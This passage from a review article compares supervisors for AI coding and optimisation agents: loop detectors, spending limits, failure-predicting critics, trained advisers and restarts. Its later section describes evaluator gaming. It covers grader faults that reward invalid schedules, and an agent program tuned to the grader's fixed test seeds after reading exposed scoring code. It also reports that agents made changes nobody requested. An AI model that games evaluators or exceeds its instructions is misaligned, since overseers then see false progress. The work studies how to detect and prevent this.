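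If the model confirms the loop, CANDID prompts it for four possible next actions. The software discards any that match the loop or declare the task finished, and the model chooses from the rest. In the clipboard example, one alternative was to type the web address directly. The filter prevents the model from confirming the loop and then pressing Ctrl+V again, unless every alternative is discarded, in which case the original action goes ahead.

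This matters for small models because they often don't follow written advice. When Lee and Choi instead gave Qwen3-VL-30B a message about its loop, it repeated exactly the same action 62% of the time. But when they sampled four actions during a loop, all four differed in 48% of cases and were identical in only 8%. The four actions were of the same general type 84% of the time, so most of the variety was in where to click or what to type.

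### CANDID's results

CANDID also has a completion check. When the agent declares a task finished, the software samples more actions and accepts the declaration only if they all agree. Before the main tests, Lee and Choi chose which parts of CANDID to use with each model, based on how often the model looped and how varied its alternatives were. The table shows the share of 361 OSWorld desktop tasks that each agent completed, averaged over five runs.

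| Model | Parts used | 50 steps: without → with CANDID | 100 steps: without → with CANDID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Loop recovery | 32.8% → 34.8% | 33.4% → 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Both | 35.3% → 38.8% | 35.4% → 39.7% |
| OpenCUA-7B | Completion check | 27.2% → 31.1% | 26.1% → 30.6% |

The gains range from 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points, but the largest, for OpenCUA-7B, is unrelated to loops. The only model that used loop recovery alone gained 2.0 points, which is a small but probably real effect because it is two to three times its standard error.

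In an ablation on Qwen3-VL-30B, loop recovery alone reduced loops, but more runs ended with the agent wrongly declaring success. The completion check alone reduced these false declarations, but more runs used up their steps. Combining the two gave the highest score. Judging a supervisor only by how many loops it breaks would overstate its benefit, because an agent that escapes a loop can still fail to finish the task.

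Lee and Choi also tested whether the timing of interventions matters, a comparison missing from the PACEvolve and AdaEvolve studies. Sampling alternatives at every step lowered the score from 35.3% to 23.5%, while CANDID's selective sampling raised it to 38.8%. This is good evidence against constant intervention, but it doesn't show that CANDID picks the right moments, because a version that intervened equally often at random might also have done well. Loop recovery sampled alternatives at 27% of all steps, so it isn't especially rare.

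On the 8-billion-parameter model, having the rule fire at the second similar action instead of the third removed nearly all the gain, while waiting for the fourth or fifth changed little. Requiring clicks to hit exactly the same point gave the best score, 36.9%. Luck may have played a part, since several settings were compared with three runs each, but looser matching brought no visible benefit. Lee and Choi don't report a version without the second stage, so it is unclear how much the model's confirmation adds. They also note that the detector may miss longer or irregular cycles.

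### Wink watches agents at work

Wink supervises a coding assistant that thousands of Meta's developers use inside their code editor. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied hundreds of runs that developers had marked with a dislike and sorted the problems into three classes. They then used a language model to look for these problems in about 42,800 runs from five weeks of normal use.

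- Specification drift: the agent failed to follow instructions (16% of runs) or made changes that nobody had requested (7%).
- Reasoning problems: the agent got into a loop (5%).
- Tool-call failures: the agent kept calling tools incorrectly, for example with invalid arguments (14%).

At least one problem appeared in 29% of runs, and some had more than one. Wink defines a loop more broadly than DeLoop does, including similar calls as well as identical ones, repeated edits to one file, and long reasoning that makes no progress. The loop rate was 2.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.6% with the more capable Claude Opus 4.5, though developers may have given Opus harder work.

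Wink's observer is a separate language model that reads the run so far at fixed intervals, every five steps in one experiment. The agent keeps working while the observer reads. After each action, the software checks whether the observer has finished and, if there is a problem to report, adds the observer's advice to the agent's conversation as a reminder that developers don't see. This avoids delays, but Nanda and colleagues found that the advice sometimes arrived after the agent had recovered.

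The Wink paper illustrates a loop with an agent that kept reading the same file, `php_syntax.md`, although the file hadn't changed. In such a case, Wink advises the agent to stop reading the file and use the copy already in the conversation. In one version of the run the agent did so and moved on, which counts as a recovery, but in the other it went back to reading the file and so had not recovered. If a different problem appears later, Wink treats it as a new case and intervenes again.

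### How often one intervention was enough

Nanda and colleagues examined 10,554 runs in which Wink had intervened. A language model read up to 15 steps after the advice and judged whether the problem had stopped and the agent was making progress. The table's last column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of all runs in the row that recovered after a single intervention.

| Problem | Runs with one intervention | Recovered | Runs with several | Recovered | One was enough |
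|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 963 | 94% | 2,414 | 74% | 27% |
| Tool-call failures | 2,604 | 92% | 1,531 | 88% | 58% |
| Specification drift | 1,627 | 88% | 1,415 | 79% | 47% |
| All | 5,194 | 91% | 5,360 | 79% | 45% |

The headline result is that Wink resolves 90% of the problems that need a single intervention. This figure excludes most runs in which the problem came back, because it covers only runs where Wink didn't intervene again. One intervention was enough in 45% of all runs, and in only 27% of those with loops. These two percentages may be slightly too low, because a second intervention sometimes dealt with a new problem.

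When the researchers checked dozens of the judge's decisions, about 86% of the runs it had marked as recovered had actually recovered. "Recovered" means only that the agent stopped misbehaving. Some agents would have stopped without advice, and some that stopped may still have written bad code.

Two experiments with a comparison group give a better idea of Wink's effect. In the first, the observer checked 711 runs without sending advice and found problems in 18.6% of 3,864 checks. In 759 runs with advice, it found problems in 15.1% of 4,168 checks. The advice seems to have prevented or ended about a fifth of the problems. Checks from the same run aren't independent, so the result is less certain than the published significance test suggests.

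The second experiment split Meta's live traffic in half for 15 days. With Wink, the share of tool calls that failed fell by 4.2%, from 5.29% to 5.07%. Tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and developers stepped in 4.2% less often. The 4.3% fall in running time was not statistically significant. Nanda and colleagues don't report the total number of sessions or whether more tasks succeeded. The improvements are modest, partly because most runs had no problem for Wink to fix. They are still worthwhile for a company with thousands of users if the token figure includes the tokens used by the observer, which Nanda and colleagues don't specify.

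The researchers looked at a sample of runs that hadn't recovered. The most common reason, at 37%, was that the agent had ignored the advice. In others, the agent had stopped too early or the tools had failed. Written advice works best when it's obvious how to get out of the loop. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that automates genetic analysis, the agent sometimes repeated a tool call because it didn't recognise that the work was done. A message that made it write its summary ended 12 of 14 such loops.

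It is also hard to tell how much a loop detector contributes to a larger system. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, combined fixed rules against repeated failures with a method for shortening old tool output. With a small context window, the combination raised the number of bugs fixed from 43 to 72 out of 169. The difference nearly disappeared with a large window, where shortening mattered less. The loop rules were active in both cases, which suggests that most of the gain came from the shortening.

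### Limits on turns, time and spending

A hard limit ends a run once it reaches a set number of turns, length of time or cost, whether or not anyone has diagnosed the problem. Many frameworks for building agents offer one, but a limit works only if it covers the loop that gets out of control. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built IAL-Scan, a tool that searches an agent's source code for loops that have no limit, without running the agent.

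IAL-Scan first translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored data, exits and limits, because an ordinary search for loop statements would miss the loops that frameworks often create through their own commands. It then links these elements in a graph and looks for paths that lead back to their start. It keeps paths that can repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to the stored data, and checks whether a fixed limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's answer doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never give that answer. Finally, a language model discards candidates that look harmless.

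IAL-Scan found 340 candidate unlimited loops in 6,549 agent projects, and the language model reduced them to 74. Hou and colleagues checked these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects (0.7% of the total). The other six had limits that the tool had not recognised. A comparison with other methods found seven unlimited loops that IAL-Scan had missed, so the true number is higher.

One confirmed case was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a template. If the model returned an empty answer, the code added a message asking for a real one and tried again, with no limit on attempts. Each attempt also made the conversation longer.

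A turn limit gives false reassurance if it applies to each run but not to the total. Suppose an agent may take 20 turns per run, and an outer loop restarts it until a checker approves the result. The agent could then keep running indefinitely. If the outer loop allows at most five starts, the total can't exceed 100 turns.

Turns, time and spending also need separate limits. One command can hang for hours within a single turn. Spending can grow much faster than the number of turns, because the model reads the whole conversation again each time. If every turn adds *c* tokens, a run of *n* turns reads

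c · n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 1,000 new tokens per turn, 125 turns add up to about 8 million tokens and 250 turns to about 31 million, although providers charge less for text that the model has recently read. Hou and colleagues recommend limits on turns, on retries and their duration, and on the size of the stored conversation.

None of these limits helps the agent make progress. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a Gemini model worked on a bug in a plotting library in five runs and used all 250 permitted steps each time. It cycled through the same search and reading commands and never edited the code. Claude and GPT-5 fixed the bug in all five of their runs. A limit of 50 steps would have saved most of Gemini's computation, but it would also have cut off at least some of Claude's successful runs, which took 74 steps on average. A detector for repeated sequences of three actions caught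 Gemini's loop without needing an estimate of how long the task should take.

Li, Xu and colleagues found that a suitable turn limit also varies between projects. In one project, failed runs averaged 45 turns and successful ones 20, but in another the averages were 36 and 31. Their system therefore sets a turn budget for each project from the length of its earlier successful runs. Exceeding the budget only prompts the language model to examine the run more closely. The system forces a stop much later, and only if the agent is also editing repeatedly, producing many errors and hitting the same error again.

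Hitting a limit does less damage in an optimisation run than in a bug fix, because the best version so far is already saved. But a limit on each attempt doesn't limit the total time a run can lose. Amazon's ten-minute limit on each evaluation, for example, didn't stop one run from losing nearly two hours to repeated timeouts.

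## When accurate warnings make agents worse

Most of the supervisors described so far helped their agents at least a little. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found that a supervisor can also do serious harm, in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (also titled *The Intervention Paradox*). They trained a small critic model that was good at predicting when an agent would fail, and let it interrupt three agents. One agent's success rate on a set of questions fell from 64% to 38%. The tasks were much shorter than an optimisation run, and the critic's warnings didn't explain what was wrong. But any supervisor that sometimes interrupts a healthy run risks causing more failures than it prevents.

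### The critic and its two interventions

The critic has only 0.6 billion parameters. It estimates how likely the agent's latest action is to end in failure, and the software normally intervenes when the estimate passes 0.6. The critic's AUROC is 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that, given a random case that ended in failure and a random case that ended in success, the critic gives the failure the higher risk 94% of the time.

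The researchers tested two interventions. One undid the action and let the agent try again. The other added a warning that the action might lead to failure and asked the agent to reconsider. An agent could take at most 15 actions per task and receive at most three interventions.

The tasks came from three benchmarks. HotPotQA questions require combining facts from several articles, GAIA research questions require tools, and ALFWorld simulates household chores in text. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. Before these runs, the researchers calibrated the critic by adjusting its estimates to match actual failure rates.

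| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Undo and retry | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 66.7 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 36.7 |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 27.8 | 31.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 | – |

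Undoing actions lowered MiniMax's score by 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. Most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance, since the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld.

### When rescues outweigh losses

Suppose an agent working alone fails on a share *p* of its tasks. With a supervisor, a share *r* of those failures become successes (the recovery rate), and a share *d* of the successes become failures (the disruption rate). The success rate then changes by

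p · r − (1 − p) · d.

This is positive when p · r + p · d > d, or

p > d / (r + d).

The right-hand side is a break-even failure rate. If an agent fails less often than this, intervening will ruin more successful runs than it rescues failing ones.

In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly by itself. With the critic, it corrected 7 of its 42 failures but got 11 of its 58 successes wrong. That makes *r* 17% and *d* 19%, which gives a break-even failure rate of 53%. Qwen's failure rate was below that, at 42%, so using the critic resulted in a net loss of four correct answers.

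The same rates can be worked out for all three agents, because Vasudev and colleagues also calculated how each would have scored if the critic had interrupted only runs that were going to fail. That score gives the number of rescues, and the actual score then gives the number of losses. These figures are for undoing actions on HotPotQA.

| Agent | Failure rate alone (p) | Recovery rate (r) | Disruption rate (d) | Break-even failure rate |
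|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43% | 18% | 18% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 16% | 9% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | 11% | 47% | 81% |

The recovery rates are fairly similar, but MiniMax lost nearly half of its successes. This table leaves out the paper's recovery and disruption counts pooled across benchmarks because they show more rescues than losses for Qwen and GLM, which is hard to reconcile with those models' lower success rates.

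When an agent rarely fails, disrupting even a small share of its successes can do more harm than good. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) applies the same calculation to robots. On one set of tasks, a robot's control program succeeded 124 times for every failure, so disrupting 1% of its successes would cause more failures than rescuing every failed run would prevent.

### Correct answers that the critic interrupted

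In every loss that Vasudev and colleagues traced, the agent already had the right answer when the critic interrupted it in its first two steps. Asked when a radio variety show was created, Qwen immediately gave the correct year, 1974, but after three interventions and a long search it answered 2004.

Interventions also led to more interventions. Qwen immediately had the correct answer when asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic objected, so Qwen began a search, and the critic objected to that too. Qwen ran out of steps without answering. The share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%, which is enough to explain the whole drop in its score.

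MiniMax was also interrupted more often than the others. Calibration cut GLM's interventions from 2.5 to 0.7 per task, but MiniMax still received 2.7, close to the limit of three. Its losses may therefore be due to the number of interruptions as well as its sensitivity to each one.

Waiting longer before intervening helped on HotPotQA. When the critic could act only after step 5, Qwen scored 53%, compared with 51% under the ordinary rule. But on ALFWorld, where Qwen rarely succeeded early, it scored 4.3% under the late rule with undoing, below the 5.8% it scored alone.

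### Why better prediction was not enough

Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds for the critic on Qwen's HotPotQA questions. Qwen scored 54% at the best threshold, 0.7, which was three points below its score without a critic. It scored 49% when interrupted at random as often as the critic had interrupted it. The critic's timing was therefore at most slightly better than chance.

A larger critic with 14 billion parameters predicted no better than the small one. Its best AUROC in four training set-ups was 0.927, against 0.936 for the small critic. The researchers didn't test whether the larger critic's interruptions did less harm.

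Even perfect prediction would have had a limited effect. A critic that interrupted only runs that were going to fail would have a disruption rate of zero, which leaves a gain of p · r. On HotPotQA this comes to 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. A larger gain would require an intervention that rescues more runs.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, explain why a failure score is a poor guide to when to intervene. At a point *h* in a run, let Q_i(h) be the expected value of intervening and Q_c(h) the expected value of continuing, both with costs included. The benefit of intervening is

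τ(h) = Q_i(h) − Q_c(h).

A failure score describes only what happens if the agent continues. Two runs can have the same high risk even if a stronger model could save one and nothing could save the other.

To measure this, the researchers replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point and tried each option from there: continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time. Better calibration couldn't separate these cases, because it changes the scores without changing their order. Training the same kind of predictor on the value of a handover instead of the risk of failure reduced the average shortfall relative to the best choice from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where solving a task earns 1.

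In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller determined when GPT-5.4 took over from the agent. With a controller trained on the outcomes of handovers, GPT-5.4 took over in 35% of tasks, and 45% of all tasks were solved. With one that acted on failure risk, it took over in 48%, and only 37% were solved. The agents were small, older models, and handing a task to a stronger model is a much more powerful intervention than a warning. A small pilot kept the same model and only prompted it to repair its work, which did better than letting it continue in at most one of eight cases.

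### What a 50-task pilot can detect

Vasudev and colleagues recommend piloting a supervisor on 50 to 100 tasks that resemble the agent's real work, to measure *p*, *r* and *d* before deploying it. The developer runs each task with and without the supervisor, keeping the model, starting state and limits the same, and counts how many failures became successes and how many successes became failures. The developer then deploys the supervisor only if the agent's failure rate is clearly above break-even.

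Their ALFWorld pilot found p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The break-even rate is 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, so the supervisor should help. The predicted gain is

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045,

or about 4.5 percentage points. The full evaluation found a statistically significant gain of 2.8 points (p-value 0.014).

This supports the pilot less well than it seems to. The 2.8 points match Qwen's result with warnings from the uncalibrated critic, but the pilot tested undoing actions with the calibrated one. That method gained 1.1 points for Qwen and 0.3 for GLM. The pilot's prediction that the critic would do no serious harm on ALFWorld was correct, but its estimate of the benefit was too high. If 0.014 is an uncorrected p-value, like those in the paper's tables, it narrowly misses the cut-off of 0.0125 that the paper's own correction sets for the best of four versions.

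A pilot this small also has wide error bars. The published rates can't come from running fifty tasks once each, because an 11% success rate would mean five or six successes, and no whole number of losses out of five or six gives 56%. Three runs per task would fit, with 16 successes, 9 of them lost, and 134 failures, 16 of them rescued. On those counts, the 95% interval for *d* runs from 33% to 77%, and the gain is 4.7 points, plus or minus 6.5. The true margin is wider because three runs of the same task are not independent.

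With 50 tasks run once each, the margin of error would be about 11 points. Distinguishing a gain of 4.5 points from zero would take more than 300 tasks. A large loss is much easier to detect. At MiniMax's rates on HotPotQA, the margin for 50 tasks is about 14 points, so a loss of 26 points would be obvious. A small pilot can therefore rule out serious harm from a supervisor, but it has too few tasks to confirm a slight benefit.

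The pilot also needs to compare two ordinary runs, because an agent's answers vary from run to run even without interruptions. Vasudev and colleagues found that taking the better of two ordinary runs would raise Qwen's HotPotQA score from 57% to 68%. The second run therefore solved 11% of the questions that the first had failed, and since both runs have the same average, it must also have failed about 11% that the first had solved. With the critic, Qwen gained 7.7% of the questions and lost 10%, which could all be due to chance. The same is true of GLM, but not of MiniMax, which lost 30% when chance would explain about 11%.

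This also makes the 56% disruption rate on ALFWorld less alarming. When an agent succeeds on only 11% of tasks, many of its successes are lucky, so a second attempt at the same task would often fail even without a supervisor.

### Choosing among finished runs

Running a task twice and keeping the better result can't disrupt a run, because nothing interrupts it. If the better result were always chosen, this method would raise HotPotQA scores by 11.0 points for Qwen and MiniMax and 6.7 for GLM, more in each case than perfectly timed interventions would. Vasudev and colleagues recommend the method when *d* is larger than *r* and there is enough compute for a second run.

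It also requires a way to tell which run was better. A language model that saw only the two answers chose correctly 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Choosing by the critic's scores gave the right run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. The gains from perfect selection are therefore an upper bound, and neither method came close to it.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) compared asking an agent to reflect when it is uncertain during a run with letting it finish and retrying if its confidence is low. Retrying after the run was more accurate for both models on all three benchmarks and took a comparable number of steps. An agent's confidence early in a long task was a poor predictor of failure, so waiting until the end provided better information for deciding whether to retry.

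Selection is much easier in an optimisation run, because the evaluator already scores every candidate. AVO's best-of-eight experiment worked this way. Multiple runs take extra compute, however, and may all still reach the same plateau.

### Advice that explains the problem

An agent that gets a bare warning learns that it may be wrong but not why. More detail doesn't help if the advice is poor or the agent can't use it. Vasudev and colleagues also tried a longer message, which the agent's own model wrote based on the task and the flagged action. Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without a critic, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

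Training the adviser makes a large difference. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to give coding agents high-level guidance every five or ten steps. The agents had up to 150 steps to fix a real software bug. The trained critics raised the success rates of six agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. An untrained critic lowered the success rate of one of these agents, GPT-OSS-120B, from 20.4% to 16.8%.

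In one case, an agent kept using a command that added a second copy of the same function to a file. The critic identified the repetition and suggested a different way to rewrite the file, which solved the task. Its feedback specified what to change, which a bare warning does not.

The agents in this test solved only 3 to 22% of tasks alone, so the critic's advice could fix far more runs than it could spoil. Gandhi and colleagues also reported the better of the two advice frequencies for each agent, which makes the gains look slightly larger.

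*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HiSentinel, a supervisor that checks an action before the agent carries it out. (A different team studied lock-in.) HiSentinel can allow the action, block it with a specific correction, or pause to ask a person. The researchers compared it with SWE-PRM, which gives corrective feedback every five steps. Both supervisors used the same small model to advise the same agent on the same 50 bugs.

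| Supervisor | Bugs fixed | Rescued | Lost | r | d | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | – | – | – | – | – |
| HiSentinel | 22 | 8 | 1 | 23% | 7% | 23% |
| SWE-PRM | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3% | 40% | 93% |

Working alone, the agent failed on 70% of the bugs, which is well above the break-even rate for one supervisor and well below the rate for the other. Recovery and disruption rates therefore depend on the supervisor as well as the agent, so a pilot with one supervisor isn't enough to approve another.

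Fifty tasks is still a small sample. Changing only how HiSentinel reused its earlier calculations altered its decisions slightly, and the number of bugs fixed fell from 22 to 18. HiSentinel also raised the share of bugs Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed from 60% to 66%, but that is only three more bugs.

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes *Caddie*, a method for training a critic to advise agents. During training, Caddie stops an agent partway through a task, generates 16 pieces of advice and lets the agent continue from the same point with each. It rewards advice that leads to success, so the critic learns to favour it. After training, the agent decides when to ask the critic for help, up to three times per task.

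A small critic trained this way raised the score of the agent it had trained with from 21.6% to 46.9% on questions that require combining facts from several passages. It also raised the score of the much stronger Kimi K3, which it had never advised before, from 38.6% to 51.0%. When Kimi K3 instead received advice from a copy of itself without this training, its score fell to 30.2%, so a capable model isn't automatically a good adviser, even to itself. *Caddie* also lets the agent choose when to ask for advice, unlike Vasudev and colleagues' critic, so its gains don't show that the same advice would be harmless if the agent hadn't asked for it.

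### Stronger agents and restarts that keep earlier work

Advice that helps a weak agent can hurt a strong one. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested SWE-PRM with Claude Sonnet 4 as the adviser on bug-fixing tasks of up to 100 steps. The weaker Qwen3.5-9B improved from 48.2% to 52.4%, but the stronger Qwen3.6-27B fell from 66.6% to 63.4%. The break-even formula would predict this if *r* and *d* were similar for both agents. The paper's explanation is that advice disrupts a strong agent's reasoning, which would mean that *d* is also higher for the stronger agent.

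Restarting runs that a small monitor predicted would fail gave better results. In a cold restart, the agent began again with nothing from the abandoned run. In the other version, it began a fresh conversation but could inspect the abandoned run's code edits and apply any that looked useful. The software didn't pass on the earlier reasoning, which might have led the agent into the same mistake.

For Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor caught 68.3% of runs that would have failed when it was set to stop about 25% of runs that would have succeeded.

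| Restart | Failures rescued, of those stopped | Successes lost, of those stopped | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66.6% |
| Cold | 20.2% | 27.5% | 66.8% |
| With earlier edits available | 28.9% | 8.8% | 71.8% |

The formula reproduces these results once it includes how often the monitor stops each kind of run. With the earlier edits, rescues add 0.334 × 0.683 × 0.289, or 6.6 points, and losses subtract 0.666 × 0.25 × 0.088, or 1.5 points. For cold restarts, both terms are about 4.6 points, so they cancel.

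Both kinds of restart used the same monitor and alarms, so the extra five points came from keeping the edits. Restarts that kept the edits used 44% more tokens than a single ordinary run, and cold restarts used 18% more.

### How far this carries over to long optimisation runs

None of these experiments involved a long optimisation run, so the following is inferred from how such runs work. An agent answering a question can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, but an optimisation run keeps its best candidate, so a bad intervention does harm mainly by using up the budget or interrupting promising work.

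A simple model shows why the remaining budget matters. Suppose *B* attempts remain and each has a chance *q* of producing a new best on the current line of work. Following the supervisor's advice uses up *c* attempts before the new approach works at all, and each later attempt then has a chance *q′*. The advice increases the expected number of new bests when

q′ > q · B / (B − c).

If switching uses up 10 attempts and 100 remain, the new approach has to be only 11% more productive than the old one to make up for them. If 15 remain, it has to be three times as productive. Vasudev and colleagues' agents had 15 actions per task, so even a brief diversion took a large share of them. False alarms from a supervisor therefore do less harm early in a week-long search than near the end, although this calculation leaves out the size of the gains.

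A supervisor that sent the kernel agent in *JustGoal* back to its best saved version would have discarded the slow rewrite that later succeeded. Saving unfinished code as a separate branch before each intervention would reduce the risk of losing such work, and the restart results suggest it could help considerably. A bad intervention can also do lasting harm by leaving a false conclusion in the agent's notes.

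These systems also give more than a warning. AVO's supervisor suggests research directions, and EvoTrias supplies an implementation plan. The results for trained critics make it plausible that such advice rescues more runs than a warning alone, but untrained advisers also did harm, so detailed suggestions are not guaranteed to help.

A pilot for an optimisation run would have to compare scores rather than count successes and failures. Whenever the trigger fires, the software could copy the run's complete state, continue one copy with the intervention and the other without it, and compare their best scores after the same amount of compute. Some pairs should continue without an intervention in either copy, to measure ordinary variation. Fifty pairs with four hours per copy would take 400 hours of processor time, a little more than two seven-day searches on one processor. Four hours may also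 be too short for a difficult rewrite to improve the score, in which case the pilot would misjudge the supervisor's best suggestions as failures.

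## Higher scores that are not real progress

A supervisor that counts only new bests treats every rise in the score as progress. But a program can score higher by exploiting a fault in the evaluator, by fitting the evaluator's particular test cases, or by making an error that the tests miss. Raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure is called gaming the evaluator. A false gain resets the patience counter like a real one and makes the supervisor's last intervention look successful. If a direction in EvoTrias led to an exploit, for example, it would be described in the next request for guidance as a success worth extending.

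### Why false gains matter more on a plateau

Suppose that each attempt has a small chance *q* of a real improvement and a small chance *e* of a false one. The share of new bests that are false is then about

e / (q + e).

If *e* is 0.5%, about 6% of new bests are false when *q* is 8%, and half are false when *q* has fallen to 0.5%. At a real limit *q* is zero, so if a supervisor keeps the agent working there, any new best will be false. These numbers are illustrative, and *e* may rise as an agent learns how the evaluator behaves.

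Qu and colleagues found faults of this kind in the public evaluators they used to test CORAL. Besides the Prism evaluator, which skipped failed test cases, they corrected one for scheduling database transactions. It computed the score as

1,000,000 / (1 + total running time),

even if the schedule broke the rules on the order of conflicting reads and writes. A valid schedule with a running time of 249 scores 4,000. An invalid one that ignored the conflicts and cut the time to 124 would have scored 8,000. Another evaluator measured how evenly a program spreads a model's sub-networks across processors, but it skipped any sub-network with no copy at all. A program could therefore look balanced by dropping the ones that were hardest to place. Qu and colleagues describe what these two faults allowed, not runs that exploited them.

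### Fitting the test cases

Ai and colleagues tested whether agents overfit when they can read the evaluator's source code. In the signal-processing task, a program removes noise from a signal, and the evaluator tests it on five fixed signals, one from each of five families, such as steps and random walks. They ran three systems three times with the source hidden and three times with it visible, when the instructions also encouraged agents to read it. They then scored each run's final program on three sets of signals: the original five, 25 new ones from the same families, and 20 that included new families and other kinds of noise.

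| System | Evaluator's source | Original signals | New signals, same families | New kinds of signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Hidden | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| | Visible | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, four agents | Hidden | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| | Visible | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| EvoTrias | Hidden | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |
| | Visible | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |

Showing agents the source raised their average score by 0.093 on the original five signals, 0.052 on new signals from the same families, and 0.009 on new kinds of signal. A little under half of the original gain therefore came from fitting the five particular signals, and most of the rest came from fitting their families. Someone who only filters signals from those families would still benefit from the fit to the families.

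The single CORAL agent kept an advantage of 0.066 on new kinds of signal, while the four-agent group and EvoTrias each did 0.020 worse. With three runs each, a loss of 0.020 could easily be chance, since two experiments with the same version of EvoTrias differed by 0.027 on this task. The drop between the original signals and the new kinds is more reliable because it compares scores of the same programs. Scores fell by 0.078 to 0.089 when the source was visible and changed by at most 0.025 in either direction when it was hidden.

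According to its comments, one CORAL program from the visible runs had settings tuned against the grader's fixed seeds, which determine the test signals. The program identified which of the five families each signal belonged to and applied a filter tuned for that family. It also copied the last input value into its output, which set one of the evaluator's error terms to zero. It scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on new kinds. An EvoTrias program written without access to the source estimated the noise level from each signal, and scored 0.719 on the original signals and 0.730 on new kinds. The two programs are not a matched pair, but a supervisor that saw only the original scores would have preferred the CORAL program, which did worse on new kinds of signal.

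On circle packing, seeing the source changed the score by less than 1%. The task asks for a single arrangement, so there are no unseen cases where a good score might not hold.

Some systems bring the evaluator's code into the search when they respond to a plateau. AdaEvolve includes the code in its request for new tactics, and EvoX gives it to the model that rewrites the search strategy. Ai and colleagues copied this design in the visible EvoTrias runs by adding the code to the guidance requests. But they also let the coding agents see the code in those runs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the overfitting came through the supervisor.

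### Two accounts of CORAL's evaluator

The CORAL and EvoTrias papers disagree about whether a CORAL agent can read the code that scores it. Qu and colleagues state in CORAL's appendix that the system copies the grader into a private directory when a run starts. They say agents can submit candidates and see scores, but cannot inspect or change the scoring code.

Ai and colleagues examined a September 2026 version of CORAL's released software and give a different account in their appendix. The private directory held the answer keys and the grader's working environment, but CORAL also linked the grader's source code into every agent's workspace. The instruction file included the code's location and an invitation to read it. By default, a rule barred one tool from reading the private directory, but agents still had unrestricted use of the command line.

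Both accounts may be accurate, because CORAL's paper appeared about five months before that version of the software. Ai and colleagues developed a competing system, but anyone can check their claim against the public code. They blocked access to the evaluator's source in every system for their main comparisons. The software version matters when comparing published CORAL scores with those of other systems, because access to the source raised the single agent's score on signal processing by 0.129.

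### A faster program with wrong answers

False gains can also come from honest mistakes. Ju (2026), in *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*, describes agents that sped up a search for neighbouring points, which physicists use to reconstruct the tracks of particles. For each point x_i, the program has to find every other point within a radius *r*:

N(i) = { j : ‖x_i − x_j‖ ≤ r }.

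The test data had 271,663 points in 12 dimensions and about 9.3 million neighbour pairs. The program had to find exactly the pairs that a brute-force comparison would.

Ju did little beyond asking OpenAI's Codex to write two goal documents, starting each goal, setting a speed target, and authorising commits and a final audit. The documents specified correctness tests and conditions for stopping, but not which changes to make. Codex completed the first goal, removing the program's dependence on a large software library, in 19 minutes. It worked on speed for another 35 minutes until it hit a spending cap, and recorded that it had not finished. Claude Code then continued from the files in the repository, with an instruction not to stop until the search took less than 200 milliseconds. Ju chose that number arbitrarily, partly because it might be out of reach and would keep the agent trying.

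| Version | Time (milliseconds) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's starting point | 360.3 | Exact |
| New memory layout | 340.6 | Kept |
| Filter on four dimensions | 315.7 | Kept |
| Reordered dimensions | 299.3 | Kept |
| Grouped memory loads | 260.3 | Failed a later audit |
| Grid in five dimensions | 408.6 | Rejected |
| Threads cooperating on each search | 488.9 | Rejected |
| First repair by the audit | 263.6 | Replaced |
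| Final repair | 267.8 | Exact |

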